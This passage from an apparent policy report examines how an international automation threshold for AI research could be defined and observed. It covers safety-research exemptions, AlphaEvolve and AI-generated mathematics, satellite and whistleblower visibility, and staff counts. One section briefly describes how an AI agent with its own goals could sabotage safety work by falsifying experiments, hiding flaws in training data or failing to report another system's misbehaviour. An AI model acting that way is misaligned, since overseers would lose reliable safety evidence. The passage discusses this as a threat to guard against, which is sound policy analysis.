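Correlations across existing models also can't show what a particular technique will do to the next one. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two versions' general ability. Anthropic's trial did part of this by rejecting any method that made a model significantly worse at general tests, but a method that made the model better would have passed.

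### Three positions on a safety exemption

IFP proposes moving resources into safety research once automation becomes too risky. It recommends that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, write guidelines before then on how much human oversight automated research needs and how to divide staff and computing power between capability and safety work. IFP does not claim that current automation justifies this shift.

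A developer would probably accept using its chips for safety research more readily than an order to leave them idle. But IFP also values safety research because solving safety problems could let automated AI research continue, so this work would bring the next round of automation closer. That might be welcome to a rival that fears losing control, but a rival that fears being overtaken would gain only a delay.

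MIRI's researchers doubt that automated alignment research can justify a short pause. Scher and colleagues concede that such a plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems doing the research would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. The draft treaty aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so the strongest automated safety researchers would probably never exist under it. Its suggested conditions for lifting the halt include years of successful alignment research and a consensus that the methods work.

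The disagreement is mainly over whether anyone could tell that automated safety research had succeeded. Anthropic's trials support IFP's optimism about failures that people can already measure. For everything else, Bowkis and colleagues offer a strong argument for MIRI's side that holds even if the agents aren't hostile.

A third approach is to exempt safety research on certain conditions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does not propose an exemption, and it counts security engineering as software research alongside experiments and infrastructure. However, its recommendations, developed from a 20-person workshop, could serve as conditions. Developers would have to understand how their systems are trained and tested, be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, and have a compelling reason to trust an AI system before relying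 on it to assess safety evidence.

These conditions deal with sabotage. An agent with goals of its own could falsify a safety experiment, hide flaws in synthetic training data or fail to report another system's bad behaviour. A state that fears losing control may therefore find unsupervised safety research more alarming than unsupervised chip design.

A state that fears being overtaken would want different conditions. It could insist that exempt methods leave general ability unchanged, or that developers publish them. Anthropic released the code from both trials, so rivals can use the methods. But publication would also spread any gain in capability. The state could also limit the chips used for exempt work, but that would conflict with IFP's plan to move more chips into that work.

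### What a full exemption would let developers reclassify

An exemption for safety research could mean that states leave it out when they measure automation, or that developers may continue it after crossing the threshold. The first kind might have the opposite effect to the one its supporters want. In the invented laboratory, safety research was the only software activity less than 90 per cent automated, so exempting it would set off a trigger that requires every software activity to reach that level.

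Relabeling other software work as safety research would also do little to lower the automated share, because the laboratory's managers would have to relabel nearly half of that work to get below 90 per cent.

The second kind of exemption offers a much larger reward, because a developer that had crossed the line could go on with anything it called safety research. Much ordinary development work would fit that description without any obvious lie:

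| Work | Safety reason | Other benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward models | Models follow people's wishes | A better product |
| Stopping reward hacking | Models don't cheat | Agents that finish the real task |
| Reducing hallucinations | Models are honest | More reliable research agents |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Outsiders can't hijack agents | Agents that can work unattended |
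| Building graders for work that people can't check | People can supervise stronger AI | Training signals for harder tasks |

A developer that did only the work in this table would still produce better models. Rivals would find it hard to object, because each project would have a sincere safety purpose and many would be run by teams that had worked on safety for years.

### What counting all safety work would discourage

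If all safety research counted, developers would have a reason not to automate it. Suppose AI does 890 of a laboratory's 1,000 units of listed work, a share of 89 per cent. The laboratory then has AI agents run 200 more units of safety tests. AI's share rises to 90.8 per cent and crosses a 90 per cent threshold, although the laboratory has only added safety testing. If people did the same tests, the share would fall to 74.2 per cent.

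The rule would therefore reward a developer for hiring safety staff, but a developer that had to use people could afford far fewer tests. In Anthropic's second trial, human researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. The extra staff would also lower the automated share and hide how little human work remained elsewhere. If the trigger instead fired when AI took over any single activity, automated safety research could set it off while people still did all the capability research.

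One compromise is to count safety work only when it changes how a frontier model is trained. Preference training and automatic graders would count, as would the examples that Sonnet 5 wrote for Opus 4.8. Testing finished models, monitoring agents and studying how existing models work would not. The exempt work still helps capability research indirectly, because test results guide the next round of training and good monitoring lets a company trust its agents with more work. The larger drawback is that alignment training would still count. A developer just below the threshold could keep its automated share down by doing less of that training, and would then release a less safe model.

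## Automated science in other fields

AI systems now prove theorems, help to study enzymes and search for drug molecules. Most of this work does little to produce better AI, so the feedback test would exclude it. But the models that do it are often general, and one that works on geometry could also work on training methods. A state that ignored automated science might therefore overlook its rival's most capable automated researchers. If it counted all automated science, its threat of sabotage would extend to laboratories that study cancer and batteries.

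### AlphaEvolve's work inside and outside AI

A user gives Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve a description of a problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an *evaluator*, a program that scores proposed solutions. Google's Gemini language models then write variations on the best programs so far. The evaluator scores them, and AlphaEvolve keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. To switch from geometry to chip design, the user replaces the description, the starting program and the evaluator.

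The first published results, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), came from four kinds of work:

| Task | Result | Benefit to later AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | More experiments, if managers use the capacity for them |
| A matrix routine used to train Gemini | Runs 23% faster and cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | Immediate |
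| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Drops unnecessary bits | Arrives with the finished chip |
| More than 50 open mathematics problems | Matched the best known answer in about 75% and beat it in 20% | Almost none |

The gain in training time is small because the routine was a small part of the job. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that saved 1 per cent of Gemini's training time, the routine had accounted for about 5 per cent of it, and even cutting the routine's running time to zero would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

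One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs. Although language models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, Gemini's faster training came from a different result, a better way to split a large multiplication into smaller pieces.

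A year later, AlphaEvolve had been used in every disputed activity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also lists uses in database software, synthetic data, safety measures for frontier models, and components of neural networks (the kind of program that underlies today's AI). Outside AI, Google reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut one type of error by 30 per cent, and helped a model for managing electricity grids find workable solutions in 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent.

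AlphaEvolve automates the search for an answer much more than the choice of question, so people still do a good deal of the work. Google's team set up most of its mathematics experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours, because a program can easily score an answer such as a packing of spheres. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

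A rule that named particular systems would also reach far beyond Google. AlphaEvolve has been on general sale since July 2026, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) of Google Cloud mention both chip design and drug discovery as problems it could help with. Researchers have also built open alternatives. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of them matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

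### What a system does and what it could do

A threshold can be based on *activity* (what AI systems are doing) or *capability* (what they could do). Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that matches its best AI researchers, and uses every copy for chemistry. The company has already met a threshold based on capability, but not one based on activity, because none of its AI research is automated.

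The argument for basing the threshold on capability is that a company could quickly switch its agents from other science to AI research. It would have to give them its training code and enough chips for experiments. The code already exists, and when OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, most of the chips involved changed purpose within a week. A rival that waited for automated AI research to begin might have only a few days' warning.

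The argument against a capability threshold is stronger, at least when the penalty is sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by arguing that the threat of sabotage pushes states toward methods that alarm their rivals less. A capability threshold would remove that incentive, because a developer that used its model only for chemistry would risk sabotage as much as one that used it to design its successor. States with leading general models would also cross the threshold at about the same time, including some of the states threatening sabotage.

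Success in another science is also weak evidence that a model can do AI research. A computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, but researchers need experiments to judge a new training method, and they have to decide whether a result from a small run will hold in a large one. A model could therefore excel at mathematics and still use most of a laboratory's computing power badly.

Capability also depends on the operator. A drug company that rents access to a general model can't change the model's weights, and it has neither the developer's training code nor the chips for large experiments. It could ask the model for a better training algorithm, but unlike the developer, it couldn't use the answer to build a frontier model.

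Scher and colleagues argue that if a system became capable of substantially automating AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, because it might find more efficient algorithms that made up for the limits on hardware. They concede that such controls would be more invasive. A deterrence regime would probably do best to use capability to decide which projects to watch and activity to decide when to respond.

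### Mathematics by the hundred

AI systems have produced more results in mathematics than in any other science in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions from an internal version of Astra. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's customer prices. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the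 average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Many of the proofs still need checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error and adds that the company revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

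A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

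For an automation threshold, who chose the questions matters more than whether every proof is right. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this. OpenAI's research agents do very little high-level planning in AI research, so a model that chose good mathematical questions by itself would be stronger evidence that this is about to change than more proofs would be.

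### Enzymes and a government programme

Credit is harder to assign in biology. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in the discovery. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since a model can help with a discovery that rests largely on other people's work. But estimates of the project's automated share would differ greatly depending on whether they included the group's four years of work.

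Governments are also paying for automated science. The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since an executive order in November 2025. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes it as the work of several agencies. Darío Gil, who runs it, wants AI agents to carry out the whole scientific method, from hypothesis to analysis. By July the department had announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The teams get access to frontier models through a shared platform.

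Most of these projects are unrelated to improving AI, but the programme as a whole is connected to AI development. Its research topics include chip design as well as fusion and minerals. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* quotes Gil on plans to build AI supercomputers and prepare data for training "next generation" AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners.

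The Department of Energy has also changed how it describes the work. In July it promised "AI-driven scientific discovery". By October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presented the same portfolio, now 297 projects, as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A foreign analyst who relied on the titles could mistake fusion research grants for an attempt to build superintelligence.

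### What counting science would do to the share

Counting automated science in other fields would distort a share trigger just as counting extra safety tests would. In the invented laboratory, adding 650 units of mathematics done by AI would raise the automated share from 83.5 to 90 per cent. Adding instead 500 units of chemistry, with people doing four fifths of the work, would lower it to 62.3 per cent.

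The unit of measurement matters even more here than for safety research. Automated mathematics would hardly register on a list weighted by computing power, but it would dominate one weighted by how long people would have needed to do the same work. At the August price of about $200 a result, all 4,000 of the October problems would have cost $800,000, a negligible part of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. This is only a rough guide, because the October model may have been more expensive to run and hard problems can cost far more. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI spent about $15 million of computing on it and used their ideas. OpenAI denies the allegations.

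### How other sciences improve AI

Some results from other fields could be used in a training run within weeks, while others would take years or might never be used in one. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Field | What it could contribute | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical methods | Faster arithmetic for training and experiments | Days to weeks |
| Optimization | Better scheduling and better ways to adjust a model's numbers | Days to months |
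| Statistics | The same conclusions from fewer trial runs | Weeks |
| Sciences with automatic checks | Practice tasks and training examples | Weeks to months |
| Materials and chip manufacturing | Better or cheaper chips | Months to years |
| Neuroscience | Designs that learn from less data | Unknown |

Numerical methods help only when they suit real computers, as a result from November 2026 illustrates. The textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. OpenAI released a proof that the number of steps the best possible method needs grows roughly as n^(9/4), or n^2.25 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For n = 10,000, the ratio between n³ and n^2.25 suggests a thousandfold saving.

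That figure ignores constant factors. If the new method needed a million times as many steps as its formula suggests, it would be faster only when n to the power 0.75 exceeded a million, which means n above 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10 million billion entries, far more than any matrix in a language model. The other half of the result is a proof that no better method exists, which can at most spare a developer's researchers from looking for one. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* notes that the paper offers no program that would make today's computers faster, and that the Lean check covers only a version of the method without division.

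Statistics could matter more, because experiments use so much of a laboratory's computing power. Suppose that repeated training runs vary by a standard deviation σ, and a team wants to detect an improvement of size d. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs it needs for each method:

n = 16σ² / d²

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ of 2 points, and the team wants to detect a difference d of 1 point, it needs 64 runs with the old method and 64 with the new one. A statistical technique that halved σ would reduce this to 16 each, so the same chips could test four times as many ideas. An automated statistician that found such a technique would have done AI research by the feedback test, even if the work began as a problem in medical trials.

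Sciences with automatic checks can also help AI development by supplying training material. Lean checks proofs automatically, which makes theorem proving a natural reinforcement-learning environment, so an automated mathematician also produces material for training its successor. The Genesis Mission could supply something similar, as Gil hopes to train language models on data from the national laboratories' simulations. A definition of AI research that includes producing training data for frontier models would already cover both.

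The slower fields matter less to a state that fears a surprise. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster, but it still has to turn better simulations into a working process and then into finished chips. Neuroscience is harder to dismiss. Scher and colleagues name brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring, as fields that a treaty might have to restrict later. They point out that people learn from far less data than current models need, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. They also think alternatives to today's methods would probably need much less computing power, so a few researchers with ordinary hardware might discover them. Nobody can usefully predict when that would happen, and counting all of neuroscience would burden thousands of laboratories to cover the few doing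 relevant work.

A rival also has less to fear from a numerical method that a developer publishes than from one it keeps for its own training runs. OpenAI released its October manuscripts under an open-source licence, so a Chinese developer can use any better algorithm they contain.

### An exemption for specific applications

The usual way to protect ordinary science is to exempt *application-specific AI*, which developers build for one domain without aiming to raise general ability. MIRI's draft treaty permits and encourages such research if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", and gives drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling as examples. The exemption therefore depends on both the purpose of the work and its effect. The draft is not quite consistent about the effect, because an earlier paragraph rules out only work that advances general capabilities "toward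 ASI levels", meaning artificial superintelligence, which would allow modest general improvements.

The model that corrects DNA sequences passes easily under either wording, because it reads only one kind of data and cannot write training code. A harder case is a *machine-learned force field*, a neural network that predicts the forces between atoms. Schrödinger, a company that makes software for drug discovery, used AlphaEvolve to train and run its force fields about four times as fast. If the gain came from something specific to chemistry, the work meets both conditions. If it came from a better way to train neural networks on the same chips, a developer could apply it to language models, and the work would fail the second condition. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That model is a Transformer, like today's language models,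 so the method may be more likely to transfer to them.

A company might use a general research agent to look for drugs. Testing molecules doesn't advance general capabilities, so the work seems to meet both conditions. But the draft exempts people who develop AI for a specific application, and it doesn't clearly cover people who use a general system for one. This omission matters little under MIRI's treaty, which would halt development before such an agent could automate AI research. Under MAIM, where developers continue to build better agents, the same exemption would cover a data centre full of automated researchers as long as they were working on chemistry.

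Exempting work based on its field would also encourage developers to relabel AI research. A developer could truthfully describe a faster matrix routine as numerical mathematics, a data-centre scheduling method as optimization, and a method for choosing training examples as statistics, and still use all three to train its next model.

A narrower exemption could cover the scientific work but leave the system subject to any rules for general models. Hours an agent spent on drug molecules would not count toward the automated share, and the DNA model, which can't do anything else, would be fully exempt. The exemption would be safest for a drug company that rents its agents, since it can't train a frontier model with them. It would be much weaker for a frontier developer's own science team, because managers could move those agents from biology to AI research.

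Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China place auditors inside organizations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. AlphaEvolve would be unusually easy to audit because every job has an evaluator that defines success. An auditor could see at once whether the evaluator rewards a molecule that binds to a protein or a language model that trains faster. But if the evaluator measured only the speed of a matrix routine, the auditor would still have to find out which models used the routine.

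## What a rival state can see of each activity

Under MAIM, the proposal that states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for automated research, a state judges its rival's work from outside, without the access to files that an auditor is given. A boundary between activities is therefore useful to that state only if the work on either side looks different from outside.

Evidence visible from outside a laboratory mostly shows how much work it does, but the automation threshold depends on whether people or AI agents do that work. A training run, for example, uses the same electricity whether a person or an agent planned it.

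### Data centres

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The main sign is cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts about construction sites as other evidence, but warns that underwater or well-guarded facilities would be hard to find.

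Epoch AI combined permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency would find more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

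Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year, so developers can use smaller clusters. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, for a training run of the same length. Algorithmic research, which leaves little trace itself, therefore also makes the rest of AI development harder to see.

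Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify a chip's work from its power use if the owner wanted to mislead the observer. OpenAI reassigned most of the chips it had taken from Astra to other models within a week, and a rival that knew only where the data centres were would not have seen the change.

### Ideas that fit on eight chips

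Many useful experiments are far too small for a satellite to find. Scher reports in his paper on checking research restrictions that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Few consumers own that much, but he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

The figure comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 pre-training innovations that developers used in the two models and in three earlier models they built on. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, estimated the computation used in its experiments and noted the hardware. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained all their models on one machine, with about 1 per cent of the capacity of eight H100s.

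Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways to get the same mathematical result and could be shown to work without a full training run. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have blocked about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2. Scher puts the GPT-2 amount at around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in about a day and a half at full speed.

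The finding measures how much computing researchers used, and they may have needed more or less. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed attempts, which may have taken far more computing. But researchers with fewer chips would have economized. Barnett also left out post-training and the closed models of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scale.

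Computing requirements are growing too. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, total computation rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, much faster than chip prices fell. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI draft treaty would ban training runs of that size, and a rival state might or might not notice a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

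Small experiments are also only part of AI research. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, and the study by Gundlach and colleagues supports this. A secret group could find promising ideas on eight chips, but it would have to test them on a larger cluster or risk using them untested. This makes secret groups easier to catch, but it doesn't help with the companies that MIRI and MAIM are mostly concerned with. A frontier developer can run its small and large experiments in the same well-known data centre, where a rival can see the building but not the experiments inside.

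### What each activity leaves behind

| Activity | Traces outside the developer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and testing ideas | Researchers' job moves, some papers | The best ideas, and whether a person had them |
| Infrastructure and other software | Hiring, code that the developer publishes | Nearly all the daily work |
| Training data | Contracts with suppliers, queries to foreign models | Data that the developer's own models write |
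| Large training runs | Chip purchases, power and heat | Whether the chips are training, experimenting or serving customers |
| Chip design | Use of design tools, foundry orders | How much of the design AI did |
| Chip manufacturing | Factories, machines, customs records | Which steps AI controls |
| Safety research | Papers, released code | Methods kept for the developer's own models |
| Science in other fields | Papers, announcements | Methods reused in training |

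Data work is partly visible because much of it involves outside companies. A supplier knows what it sold, and Anthropic could count the exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Chinese developers. But a developer that replaces its contractors with its own models no longer receives their invoices, so a rival would lose sight of the work as AI took it over.

Chip design leaves better records, because designers depend on outside companies for software and manufacturing. A designer needs a kit of specifications from the foundry that will make the chip, so the foundry knows about the project well before production. Once the chip is on sale, a rival can buy one and take it apart to work out its performance. Synopsys and Cadence, which supply design software, are American, so they would probably help American officials more than Chinese ones. Washington would therefore find it easier than Beijing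 to police a boundary that included chip design.

Developers publish safety methods and mathematical proofs partly because they lose little by doing so, but they keep their best training methods secret. A rival state that relied on papers would see a great deal of automated mathematics and very little of the automated AI research, which matters most.

### How many people to watch

People leave traces that software doesn't, because they change jobs, travel, and talk to friends. The number of people worth watching depends on which activities count as AI research, and Scher's range runs from thousands to tens of millions.

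| Activities inside the boundary | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading frontier model development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; one laboratory head would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget |
| All research at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists |
| Frontier AI research more broadly | Tens of thousands | Scher's middle estimate; about 70,000 people attend the top conferences |
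| Chip design and manufacturing too | About 1 million | Staff of ten large hardware companies |
| All software development | Tens of millions | An estimated 47 million professional developers |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six models, from 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then rounded up generously because other developers, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough to show how many contributors they have.

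If an intelligence agency needed one analyst for every 50 people it followed, it would need 100 analysts for the staff of the leading AI companies and 940,000 for all professional software developers. Counting a broad range of activities as AI research would give an AI developer fewer places to hide research, but a rival state could not watch most of the people doing those activities.

Automation weakens this trace as well. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research. Agents don't reveal a laboratory's work by changing jobs or complaining to friends, as employees can. A laboratory close to full automation would employ fewer people whom a rival might recruit or observe, and those who remained might know little about what the agents were doing.

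### Which methods need the rival's consent

Scher lists 28 ways to gain confidence that nobody is breaking a ban on research, grouped by target, such as secret projects and declared companies. For deterrence without a treaty, whether a method needs the watched state's cooperation matters more than its target.

| Does the watched state have to cooperate? | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; the search for unknown ones; sting operations |
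| In part | 3 | Monitoring of chip-design tools; monitoring of chip factories; tests of AI models for unexplained gains |
| No, but they protect secrets and don't reveal the rival's work | 2 | Guarding models that can do AI research; guarding algorithms and data |
| Yes | 19 | Interviews; lie detection; international search warrants; leaders' public commitments; AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of work devices; signed attestations by staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; controlled workplaces; review of training methods; monitoring of what AI systems are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring of chip use; lists of approved models; limits on developing AI that can do AI research |

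Some of these placements are debatable. For example, a state could interview a researcher who had emigrated, and a sting operation abroad would be an intelligence operation with the usual risks. But moving a few entries wouldn't change the main result. The methods that work without consent are good at discovering that a project exists, but nearly all the methods that could show how much of the work AI has taken over need access to the developer's code, records or chips. Scher thinks automated code review and monitoring of AI use would be the best methods for declared companies, and both need that access.

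A state can test a rival's released models, as anyone can. Without an agreement, though, a better model doesn't show whether people or machines did the research, because developers are expected to improve their models. Under Scher's imagined agreement, a sudden gain would be suspicious because the rules should have stopped it.

Hardware is easier to watch without consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs, and a state could use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It warns that energy monitoring may catch only large violations, and that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, next to a power plant or beside a large body of water that absorbs the heat.

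Whistleblowers may be the best source on automation that a state can use without its rival's cooperation, because an employee can know whether people or AI systems do the work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, and asylum for a whistleblower's family. Without a treaty, however, the watched state would treat a whistleblower as a spy.

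A treaty would help even with methods that states can use alone. Nuclear agreements from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. A state under MAIM alone has made no such promise. But a treaty might not give inspectors access when they most want it. Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a state refuse in this way, but no member has ever requested one of its short-notice inspections.

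### The dispute over observability

Critics of MAIM think these gaps could make the scheme dangerous. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would watch chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data could matter as much. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials even though they had followed Chinese AI for years. Progress might also be too fast to observe, or spread over too many laboratories. And a spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods, so the watching could itself raise tensions.

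Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or that they might miss a powerful new model design.

False alarms are likely to be common if crossing the threshold is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of having crossed it, and that intelligence analysts raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where it has and 10 per cent of cases where it hasn't. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. If a government responded to every alarm with sabotage, about seven in ten of its targets would not have crossed the threshold. A vague boundary would make this worse, because analysts would disagree about what to look for.

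Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable and visible in time to react. AI development has no such moment, since a developer could approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They add that a state could deliberately make its progress hard to judge, so that rivals wouldn't know where or when to strike.

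Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race. Without MAIM, they argue, states would see just as little and have fewer agreed steps short of war. They also think AI companies are easy to spy on because security at most of them is very lax. They add that a state would reveal something by resisting demands for transparency, and that the threat of sabotage might persuade rivals to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. They defend ambiguous threats by noting that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and that nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

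This is a reasonable defence of having some deterrence rather than none, but it gives less support to a threshold based on full automation. A blackout is obvious to everyone, however vague the threat that deters it, whereas a laboratory that has just automated its last research task may look the same as it did the month before. The point about lax security is stronger, since a spy inside a company's network could see who writes the code. But the threshold would then depend on a weakness that developers have good reason to fix. Arnold also thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones. If so, Beijing would know far better than Washington whether its rival had crossed the threshold.

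### Whether the fastest work is the hardest to see

The activities that matter most to a government that fears a surprise within months are mostly the least visible. A developer can choose experiments, improve training code and generate data inside one building. Chip factories may matter more over a decade, but they are much easier to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody today can build a secret factory for leading AI chips.

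Large experiments are the main exception, since they are important and hard to hide. How well a rival could see an intelligence recursion therefore depends on how much computing power automated researchers need. That question is unsettled, and it also determines whether the software loop accelerates. If most progress requires large experiments, a recursion would be slower and would need big data centres. If small experiments are enough, it could be much faster and run on a cluster too small to spot by satellite. Running the automated researchers may not reveal it either, since running a finished model takes relatively few chips, as Scher notes.

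## Ways of writing the boundary, tested on the hard cases

If two governments wanted an automation threshold that both could apply, they would have to write down its boundary. Existing treaties, bills and proposals offer five ways to do this. Drafters can list the activities that count, judge work by its purpose, measure how much the work speeds up progress, look at who does it and with how much computing power, or appoint a body to revise the boundary as AI changes.

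Six cases show where each approach goes wrong. In all of them, AI agents do nearly all the work at a frontier developer:

- *A faster training routine.* Agents find a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which cuts the computation for a training run by 1 per cent.
- *A reinforcement-learning environment.* Agents write 100 practice tasks in software repair, and the next model trains on them.
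- *A new chip layout.* Agents shrink the arithmetic units of a chip that will reach the developer's data centres in about a year.
- *An interpretability tool.* Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Agents build software that shows which internal features led to an answer, and the safety team uses it to look for deception.
- *A port.* Agents translate a widely used code library into another programming language without changing what it does.
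- *A mathematics agent.* A general model works through open problems in geometry.

The feedback test gives fairly clear answers. The routine and the practice tasks count because they improve the next model within weeks. The chip layout also counts, though its effect takes longer. The interpretability tool doesn't count until somebody uses it to change how a model learns. The port and the geometry don't count either, though a rival would want to know about the model that does the geometry.

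### A list with exclusions

Nuclear inspectors have used a legal definition of research since the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they were inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing inspection agreement. A country that does so must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and say where it takes place, even if the research uses no nuclear material.

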